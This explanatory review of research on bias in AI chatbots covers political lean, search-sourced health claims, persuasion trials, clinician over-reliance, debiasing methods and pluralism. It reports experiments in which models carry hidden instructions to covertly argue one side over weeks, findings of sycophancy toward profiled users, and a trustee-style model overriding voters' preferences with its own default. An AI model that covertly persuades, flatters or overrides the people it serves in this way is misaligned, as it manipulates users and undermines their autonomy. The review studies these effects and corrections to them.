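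A system prompt can also fail to override what a model has learned. Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. When they asked which country had acted more justifiably, the odds in China's favour were still about 4 to 1, down from about 22 to 1 without the instruction.

### What live search brings in

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on who has published pages on the topic. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots with questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links to sources. Research institutions accounted for 49.1 percent of the links, businesses that sell treatments to consumers for 23.4 percent, and government and other public bodies for only 3.7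 percent.

Many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. A clinic that puts such a claim on its website can reach patients through a chatbot without paying for an advertisement or influencing the model's training. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, says chatbots present the information as "a sort of ground truth" with a small link to a source that looks reputable.

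Of the links to businesses, 17.3 percent led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that the researchers hadn't asked about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages on stem cells purely to appear in related searches.

The share of links to businesses ranged from 0.8 percent for Grok to 53 percent for Meta's Llama, with Claude at 4 percent, DeepSeek at 8 percent, ChatGPT at 24 percent and Gemini at 28 percent. These differences might come from the search engine used, how it ranks pages or which sources the model tends to cite, but not from the supply of commercial content, since all six models could in principle find the same web pages.

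These figures count links and don't measure the quality of the advice. A chatbot could link to a clinic and still warn that the clinic's treatment is unproven. *Using A Google Web Search Analysis to Assess the Utility of ChatGPT*, an early comparison, found that ChatGPT's answers about stem cell therapy drew mostly on academic and government sources, while Google's also drew on commercial ones. Connecting chatbots to live search may have removed some of that advantage.

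### What an audit in one setting can establish

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models about nearly 500 midterm races through their developer interfaces and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it wasn't simply predicting the winners.

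OpenAI objected that Convovo's test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports that objection, since ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 0.3 percent of its answers to requests for voting advice. Convovo's result could still be relevant to a company that builds a voting guide on GPT and instructs it to name one candidate.

Averaging over several settings doesn't produce a single correct figure either, because the average depends on how often people use the model in each setting. Suppose a model leans 2 points to the left when it answers bare questions and 0.5 points when it drafts emails. Its average lean is 1.85 points if bare questions make up 90 percent of its use and emails the rest, but 0.65 points if those shares are reversed.

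A finding is more likely to hold in a new setting if it has already held in several different ones, as the broad order of outcomes did in Trhlik and colleagues' study. Rewording the same question many times is a much weaker check. A hospital that wants a model to write discharge letters should therefore test it on discharge letters, in its patients' languages and with the system prompt, memory and search tools the finished product will use. It should repeat the test whenever any of these changes, even if the model stays the same.

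## Do biased answers change what people believe and decide?

A biased answer affects a reader only if it changes what they believe or do. A hospital can test its discharge letters for bias, but the test won't show whether anyone acts on them. If the daughter's chatbot favours surgery, she may have favoured it already, or she may trust the family doctor more.

Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a chatbot's advice, so they compare groups. They assign people at random to a biased model or a neutral one, because people who choose their own chatbot may pick one that shares their views. Measuring opinions before and after a conversation with the biased model can't isolate the effect of the bias, since any discussion of a subject can change minds. If support for a policy rises by 8 points after a chat with the biased model and by 6 points after a chat with the neutral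 one, the bias accounts for only 2 points.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that on little-known subjects that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing, even a neutral model moved Democrats and Republicans to the left, and a liberal model moved them no further. Without the neutral group for comparison, the whole shift would have looked like the effect of the liberal model's bias.

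### Models told to take a side

Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans talk to GPT-3.5, which either had hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative or served as a neutral control. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four public services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. About 54 percent of the people who got a biased version recognised the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing the bias gave some protection, and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete.

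An assistant can also influence people while they write. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote with an AI autocomplete that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. Afterwards, their views were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the views of people who wrote without it. This was true even of those who accepted none of its suggestions. Roughly three-quarters of those who had the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

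According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, biased AI suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people prewritten arguments, so the act of writing seems to matter as well as the content. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from ideas an opinionated assistant offered. Writers can therefore produce a more one-sided essay than they would have written alone, even if they agree with every sentence in it.

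### Models left as they are

Those experiments show what a company could do by instructing its model to favor one side. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, also tested models without such instructions. Their 1,523 American participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers selected the models that had given the most liberal and the most conservative survey answers. Each participant had a three-minute chat with one of these models, a chat with a model told to present both sides, or no chat. The researchers told some of the liberal and conservative models to argue their side, and told others only to stay on the topic.

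The models that argued a side moved people towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than the uninstructed models did. Neither the uninstructed models (−0.2 points) nor the balanced chat had a detectable effect.

Aldahoul and colleagues stress that they ruled out the smallest effect they had considered meaningful. Converting their odds ratios puts that threshold at about 4 points, which is rather high, since many campaign advertisements achieve less. Their data support a stronger conclusion, because the same conversion puts the upper limit of the confidence interval at about 1.5 points, though an effect of one point remains possible.

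It's also unclear how much the chats leaned to one side. Only half of the uninstructed conversations ended on the side that the model's survey answers had predicted, compared with 60 percent of the instructed ones. The lack of an effect may therefore be due as much to questionnaires predicting conversations poorly as to people resisting bias.

Ordinary assistants change how their users come across to others. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version for them, based on their rating of the proposal, their notes or their own paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 percent of the time, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred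 it to their own. Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which version they had. They rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI version.

The distortion affects other people, even though the writer's own opinion may not have changed, and it doesn't lean left or right. In a further experiment, readers found AI-assisted text more persuasive when the AI had misrepresented the writer more. Anyone who judged public opinion from such text would also think the public more polarised than it is.

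### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it regularly to talk about whatever they liked. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The others had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

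| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. For support for the monthly payment, the confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

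One reason is that people seldom saw the argument. Basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the effect was small even on people who did see the argument. The instructions raised the share of people who saw it by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open argument. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings saw over twice as many arguments as people whose conversations had offered few, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention is probably a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

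The covert effect showed no sign of building up in weekly surveys. It was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the argument in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the week before. The effect may fade, but people weren't randomly assigned to these groups. In a side experiment, participants had to discuss social media with a chatbot, and some got a version instructed to be positive about it. The positive version's effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later, so the effect of a direct discussion can last for weeks.

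Members of the covert group rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale of how much it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, but they didn't use it any less during the study.

Velez and colleagues tested a cautious instruction about one policy. A bias acquired in training could affect answers on thousands of topics, though an audit would then have more chances to detect it. We can also learn little from the experiment about users who ask outright whether basic income is a good idea. Such conversations are rarer but more like the open argument, except that the model often doesn't disclose that it is taking a side.

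### Doctors and judges

Professionals should be harder to mislead because they can check advice against what they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

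About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given flawed advice scored 73 percent for their reasoning, and the others scored 85 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Only half of the first group's recommendations contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

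In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then see an AI assistant's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

When the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. Nearly all of these were cases where the doctor thought that a source supported the assistant:

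| Doctor's view of the sources | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| At least one supports the wrong answer | 15 of 23 |
| None supports it | 2 of 25 |

The numbers are small, and a wrong answer that seems to have support may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. Still, careful users are told to check the source, and doing so didn't protect these doctors when the source seemed to support the wrong answer.

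Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers.

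Most of these trials concern individual errors rather than a consistent bias. One exception is a randomized study by Jabbour and others, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations of the recommendations didn't remove the effect. A bias in values would be even harder to catch, because a doctor may recognise a wrong diagnosis but can't tell from an 81-year-old's scan that a recommendation gave too little weight to the patient's dread of recovery.

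There is less evidence in law. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to get an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. Judges who got the targeted training were more likely to adopt the assistant. This design can show how access to AI affects a court, but not how a bias in the AI's answers does, because no group got a deliberately slanted version. To test whether a formalist model makes judges more formalist, researchers would have to give some judges a version whose answers apply rules strictly and others a version whose answers take the circumstances into account.

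### The argument from scale

The usual argument for taking the bias seriously, even if a typical conversation moves hardly anyone, is that a popular model has an enormous number of conversations. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete study, told Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

A single model can have a larger net effect than human advisers who together have just as many conversations, because the advisers' leans partly cancel out. Suppose that 10 million voters each ask for advice about a referendum, and that the advice switches one vote in 100 to the side the adviser favors. If the voters consult 50,000 human advisers with 200 clients each, every adviser switches two votes. When each adviser is equally likely to favor either side, the typical imbalance is 2 × √50,000, or about 450 votes. If all the voters ask the same model instead,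 it switches 100,000 votes in one direction, a net effect over 200 times as large.

This calculation assumes that everyone asks, that the effect lasts until the vote, that every user gets the same lean, and that no other source counteracts it. Relaxing the first three assumptions one after another gives:

| Assumption | Votes changed on balance |
|---|---|
| Everyone asks one model | 100,000 |
| Only one voter in 20 asks | 5,000 |
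| Half of those effects fade before the vote | 2,500 |
| Models with 40 percent of the users lean the other way | 500 |

Five hundred changed votes alter the margin by 1,000, which would decide only a very close referendum. Campaigns, newspapers and friends could reduce the number of changed votes further. The contrast with human advisers is also overstated, because their biases aren't random. Doctors have similar training, and a newspaper can give millions of readers the same slant.

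The second row of the table matters a good deal in practice. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in late September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. At the 0.5 percent rate, someone who has 100 conversations a month would discuss elections or voting about once every two months. People who have these discussions are probably unusually interested in politics, and the views of such people tend to be the hardest to change.

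The one-point shift from eight weeks of covert argument, on the other hand, is an average that already includes people who never encountered the argument, so it doesn't need to be reduced further to account for how rarely people encounter it. If the estimate were accurate and applied to all 10 million voters, it would amount to 100,000 voters. The true shift could also be zero, and an experiment would need far more than 3,160 people to distinguish a one-point shift from none.

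Wrong medical choices add up, whereas votes changed in opposite directions cancel out. A patient who has an operation he would otherwise have declined is not helped when another patient misses one he needed. If a model tips one patient in 100 towards the wrong choice, that makes 10,000 wrong choices among a million patients, whether or not other advisers lean the other way. A second opinion from the same model will also probably repeat the mistake.

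### When the answer is better than the belief

The same influence can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics, and 34.4 percent of the participants reversed their view. The share was only 22.1 percent among those who had first read a strong warning that the model was politically biased. Distrust may protect people from slanted answers, but in this study it made them less likely to correct a false belief.

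A biased answer can leave someone better informed. Suppose the daughter believes that the operation kills 20 percent of patients, and a chatbot tells her 3 percent. The real figure is 5 percent, so the answer errs in favour of surgery, but it is much closer to the truth than her earlier belief. To judge the effect on her, a researcher has to compare the answer with what she would otherwise have relied on, which might be a good surgeon or a frightening story from a neighbour. This comparison can show whether her estimate of the risk became more accurate, but not whether she now gives the right weight to her father's dread of recovery, because there is no correct weight to measure against.

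## Which corrections work, and at what cost?

Developers can try to correct a bias by changing the training text, the post-training, the prompt, the model's activations or what the user sees. Some corrections give the model better information, such as a product's missing price or passages from the web. A bias in values is harder to correct, because a model can have all the facts about the father's operation and still give too little weight to his dread of recovery. Corrections can also make answers vaguer, less accurate or more flattering to the user, so a test that measures only the bias can make a correction look better than it is.

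### Changing the training text

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) suggest pretraining on more text from the people whose views a model should represent. They present this as a promising but untested idea.

A developer could also balance the politics of existing text. By Ceron and colleagues' count, Olmo 3's main pretraining collection has almost twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Deleting the surplus would remove less than 2 percent of the collection but more than two in five of the left-leaning documents, along with any accurate information in them. The lean might also return when the model trains on Olmo 3's example answers, which are even more one-sided. Political balancing wouldn't correct other biases, such as the use of an abandoned kidney formula, so the developer would need a separate correction for each.

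### Consistency training

Post-training is easier to change because it uses far less text. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes a method that needs only about 1,000 prompts. In its test, a model gets the same request about both subjects in each of 50 pairs, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. An AI judge compares the two replies for differences in framing, such as caveats that appear in only one of them. The resulting "sentiment consistency" score would be 100 percent if the judge found no slant in any pair. Another judge scores how helpful each reply is, because a model could otherwise do well by hedging about everything.

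The training doesn't use these pairs. It works as follows:

1. A model went through Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and picked out about 500 with a clear left–right divide.
2. The researchers made 500 prompts asking how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person is, and 500 that say only "Tell me about" a topic.
3. For each "Tell me about" prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample answers, one as a covert left-wing activist and one as a covert right-wing activist.
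4. The model in training, Qwen3-14B, answered all the prompts. Its "how good" and "how bad" answers earned a reward for helpfulness alone, from −4 for the least helpful to +2 for the most helpful.
5. A judge placed each "Tell me about" answer on a scale between the two samples. The reward was a score for balance multiplied by a score for helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning made answers with high rewards more likely.

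The multiplication in step 5 discourages evasion:

| "Tell me about" answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the samples, substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Midway between the samples, fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A somewhat slanted answer with real content therefore earns more than a balanced one that avoids the question.

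Training raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. Scores from three other AI judges also showed a large improvement, although the trained model's sentiment consistency was only 45.2 percent with one of them. On a separate test of paired political requests, refusals fell from 4 percent to zero.

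The training also changed behaviour it hadn't targeted. Qwen's choices between American policies moved towards the centre, though they stayed left of it. Its choices between outcomes for different people implied unequal values for the lives of white people and of other racial groups, by a factor of about 38 on average before the training and about 3 afterwards.

The main risk is false balance. The method gives the highest reward to an answer midway between two activists, but that answer is wrong if the evidence favours one of them. The researchers accept that the midpoint isn't always the consensus position, and they expect their method not to change consensus positions. But their main results measure slant, helpfulness and preferences, not accuracy. Some of the test pairs are also poorly matched, such as empathy and logic, or systemic racism and rugged individualism. There may be good reasons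 for a model to discuss these differently, but the test would count that as bias.

### Instructions in the prompt

On its website, Anthropic uses a system prompt to tell Claude to be even-handed, but this prompt is absent when developers connect to the model directly. The same researchers added it to Claude Opus 4.7 and repeated their test. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, mainly because fully helpful replies became partly helpful ones. A company can add such an instruction in minutes, but the answers become vaguer.

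An instruction can also reduce one bias while making another worse. People sometimes improve an estimate by averaging several guesses. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether the same method works for models. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for one estimate, it answered 2 percent. When asked for five estimates and a weight for each, it gave figures from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

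In the clearest comparison, four models solved two kinds of problem. Framing problems described the same groups by their success rates or by their failure rates, which shouldn't affect the answer. Base-rate problems required the models to combine new evidence with how common something is. For example, if 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only an 8.3 percent chance of having it. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

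| What the prompt asked for | Framing problems | Base-rate problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 7.89 | 5.05 |
| Several estimates | 0.08 | 7.75 |
| Several estimates with weights | 2.13 | 10.51 |
| The arithmetic, step by step | 0.00 | 0.76 |

Asking for weighted estimates cut the framing error by almost three-quarters but doubled the base-rate error. The effect also depended on the model. In another experiment, Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100 percent. Asking for several estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.

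Working through the arithmetic helped with both kinds of problem, but only because the prompt contained every number needed for a correct answer. No calculation gives the right weight for the father's dread of recovery. The results show that a developer can't assume a remedy tested on one bias or one model will work on others. They don't show how several estimates would affect political or medical leanings, because Jhang studied errors of judgement instead.

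### Changing the activations

Anyone who has a model's parameters can alter its activations while it writes, without retraining it. But when Pradhan and colleagues did this to Qwen, they replaced a lean towards its own side with a larger lean the other way. A smaller change might bring the average lean close to zero, but the right size could differ from question to question. A large change can also garble the replies, as it did with Ministral. Shapira and colleagues removed weights to try to make models agree less with users, but this also made the models less open to good corrections.

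### Three ways to reflect disagreement

All these corrections try to make an answer lean less. Sorensen and colleagues propose a different aim for questions on which reasonable people disagree, which is to reflect the disagreement. They call this pluralism and define three forms:

- Overton pluralism means covering the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable at a given time.
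- Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion, a political philosophy or a particular value.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50 percent of people want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access for cars. The three forms would produce very different replies:

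| Form | What a user sees | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three positions | That half of the people favour one of them |
| Steerable | An answer built on the user's priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | The case for other priorities |
| Distributional | One position, which is broad expansion for about 50 users in 100, exemptions for 30 and current access for 20 | The other two positions |

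If a model covers all three positions in every reply, it can't also give one position alone in half of its replies. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, an analysis of earlier models, found that post-training had changed models from varying their answers to combining them. Base models gave different answers on different runs, whereas assistants tended to include several of those answers in one longer reply.

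Covering the range of views also conflicts with adapting to the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' replies with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that the models covered fewer of those claims once the user revealed a belief. A user who asks about car-free streets and mentions a disabled parent may want an answer that puts access first, but may also need to hear that some disabled residents support such streets.

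When a developer matches a model's answers to a population's views, the result depends on which population the developer chooses. Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can match the overall population perfectly and still be very wrong about groups within it. Suppose that 80 percent of cyclists and 20 percent of drivers support a plan, and that the two groups are equally large. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall support of 50 percent right, but is wrong by 60 points about each group.

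### What each form costs

A model that presents the range of reasonable answers needs a standard for which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A popular false belief could qualify under the second condition. They recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. In the car-free streets example, the model would list all three positions with the share of support for each.

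Current models fall far short of covering the range of viewpoints. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assessed eight models on 60 questions with the help of 1,208 Americans. The models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), these scores were moderately lower for models that seemed more politically neutral. An inoffensive, centrist answer can still leave out most of what people think.

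Users seem to accept balanced answers fairly well. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate replies on 20 issues. For the balanced version, GPT-5.4 wrote a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 100:

| GPT-5.4's reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
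|---|---|---|
| Argues the rater's side | 74 | 75 |
| Balanced | 68 | 69 |
| Default | 60 | 72 |

Switching from the default to the balanced reply would therefore lower GPT's approval by 3 points among liberals and raise it by 8 among conservatives. The loss of approval was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced reply than for one that took their side. Some participants objected to hearing another side at all, and one wrote that there "are not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

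Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, so their results don't show that two paragraphs would suit a factual question. People may also approve of a reply that isn't useful. A two-sided reply about car-free streets could easily omit the exemptions that 30 percent of people want, and the daughter may still not know what to do after reading good cases for both surgery and waiting.

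Steering helps with that, because the model can reason from the father's own priorities. But it can also make the model more sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), 14 models agreed with users inappropriately 7 percentage points more often when a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the question. A profile of somebody else made little difference. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personal information made models more open to the user's opinion in debates, and that basic demographic details alone had this effect in the model it examined most closely. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase in sycophancy in GPT-5.1 when it added context from the user.

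A developer can reduce this risk by separating values from facts. If the father would rather die suddenly than spend months recovering, the model's recommendation should change while its estimate of the risk of death stays at one in twenty.

Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It is a poor choice for advice, because each user gets one view more or less at random. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that the model will often repeat a harmful opinion if it is common. Even a close match to a group's answers can leave people out. If 70, 20 and 10 percent of a group choose answers A, B and C, a model that gives those answers 70, 30 and 0 percent of the time is off by at most 10 points on any answer, yet never gives the one that one person in ten chose.

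A more elaborate system doesn't necessarily work better. *VITAL* (2025) tested pluralism on health questions and found that prompting a single model generally worked better than a method that combines several, though the models tested are now old.

### Settings for evidence and uncertainty

People already try to correct chatbots by writing standing instructions, such as telling the chatbot to challenge them or to skip disclaimers. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, collected 128 of these instructions from Reddit. About 92 percent dealt with at least one of ten problems the researchers had identified in how chatbots convey knowledge, including hedging, unreliable citations, the range of viewpoints and sycophancy. Users copied instructions from one another with little evidence that they worked.

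Clark and colleagues call their list of problems the Epistemic Alignment Framework. They divide a user's preferences into three parts. The first is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the balance between error and ignorance, where 0 means leaving out anything doubtful and 1 means covering as much as possible. The second ranks ways of presenting an answer, and the third lists aids for judging it, such as citations. The chatbot has a corresponding profile, which is misaligned with the user's preferences if the two differ by more than an acceptable amount.

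They propose replacing improvised instructions with an interface that has four features:

- Settings for matters such as citations, uncertainty and the variety of perspectives, which stay in place between conversations.
- Notes in each answer that show how the settings affected it.
- Suggested changes to the settings, based on how the person uses the chatbot.
- Examples that explain what each setting gains and loses.

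The daughter could ask for risks as numbers, a source for each one, and an explanation of where surgeons and geriatricians disagree. If she chose to leave out anything doubtful, she might see only the results of large trials and miss her surgeon's own record, which rests on fewer patients but may be more relevant to her father.

Clark and colleagues proposed this design but didn't test it on users. When they reviewed ChatGPT and Claude in early 2025, neither had such settings or any way to check whether the chatbot had followed a preference. People who share prompts on Reddit are probably more interested in adjusting a chatbot than most users are, so the default answer would still matter a great deal.

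The settings could also strengthen a user's existing bias. Someone who distrusts doctors could tell the chatbot to prefer patients' forums to medical guidelines. Clark and colleagues warn that following users' preferences at the expense of everything else may lead to sycophancy. A developer could let users choose how much evidence they see but not which conclusion it supports, although a user who excludes enough sources can still change the conclusion. The notes in each answer might also lead users to trust it too much. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which even random citations increased people's trust.

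### Disclosing the model's position

A simpler remedy is for an assistant to say which side it favours so that users can take that into account, but Pradhan and colleagues found that assistants often don't say.

But knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it. In Fisher and colleagues' small experiment, biased models swayed people who noticed the bias about as much as those who didn't. Open argument was also persuasive in the basic income study. A warning can also lead people to reject good corrections, as it did when ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions. None of these experiments had a model state its own view and then give ordinary advice, so the effect of disclosure in normal use is uncertain.

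It is also unclear what a model like Muse should disclose, since the strong positions it took in forced choices didn't show in its advice. Disclosing such a position could persuade some users to adopt it when they would otherwise have received neutral advice.

Disclosing the assumption behind a recommendation avoids this problem. If the reply includes "This advice puts extra years of life ahead of an easier recovery," the daughter can compare that priority with her father's wishes, even if the model has no stable opinion about surgery. Disclosure makes the reply longer, and the stated assumption may not have determined the advice, just as the models in Basu's test could acknowledge a preference that had little influence on their answers. A hospital could check by reversing the stated priority and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

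## Who decides what counts as an unbiased answer?

Every correction moves a model's answers towards some standard, and someone has to choose that standard. The choice is hardest when two of the four baselines, verified fact and equal treatment, require different answers. If a user asks whether genetically modified food is safe to eat, a reply that gives equal space to both sides misleads the user, because scientists largely agree that the food is safe. Equal treatment makes more sense if the user asks whether the government should pay a pension to everyone over 65, because economists can estimate the cost but have no special authority on how much working people owe the old.

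People also disagree about which questions are matters of fact and which are matters of opinion, and whoever decides this also decides much of what counts as an unbiased answer. Psychologists study unconscious bias with experiments, so a researcher might judge an answer about it by the evidence. A US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it treats as a destructive ideology. By that standard, a model that attributes a hiring gap to unconscious bias may be slanted even if it cites good studies.

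### Delegates and trustees

The same conflict arises when a model acts on someone's behalf. In political theory, a delegate votes as the people she represents would, while a trustee votes for what she thinks is best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models in both roles. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, voted on policies on each one's behalf. Experts largely agree on five of the policies, such as restricting carbon emissions, and disagree on the others, such as raising the minimum wage.

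As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a "yes" and a "no" would each serve the person, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores for each option:

*U* = Σ αᵗ*u*ₜ

Here *u*ₜ is the score for period *t*, which runs from 0 to 5, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. Suppose that restricting emissions would cost a coal miner his job but benefit him later, so "yes" scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and "no" scores 60, 55, 50, 50, 45 and 40. If α is 1, "yes" wins by 360 to 300. If α is 0.3, "no" wins by 83 to 63. (Another version used only one short-term and one long-term score, and the results below combine the two.)

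When the trustee gave most weight to the long term, its votes usually moved towards expert opinion on the five consensus policies. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. On contested policies, the votes moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave when the prompt didn't describe a voter. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. The size of the shift depended heavily on the voter:

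| Imaginary voters | Delegate's votes that match the model's default on contested policies | Trustee's votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Fulay and colleagues conclude that a model acting as a trustee can promote people's welfare where experts agree but risks paternalism where they don't. The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the risk. Every model's default opinion already agreed with the experts on all five consensus policies, so a trustee that simply followed that opinion would have agreed with them too. Researchers would need policies on which the default contradicts the experts to tell whether a trustee is following the experts or its own opinion. GPT-4o mini did depart from both on tariffs, where acting as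 a trustee cut its agreement with experts from 64 to 3 percent, probably because it couldn't produce consistent scores.

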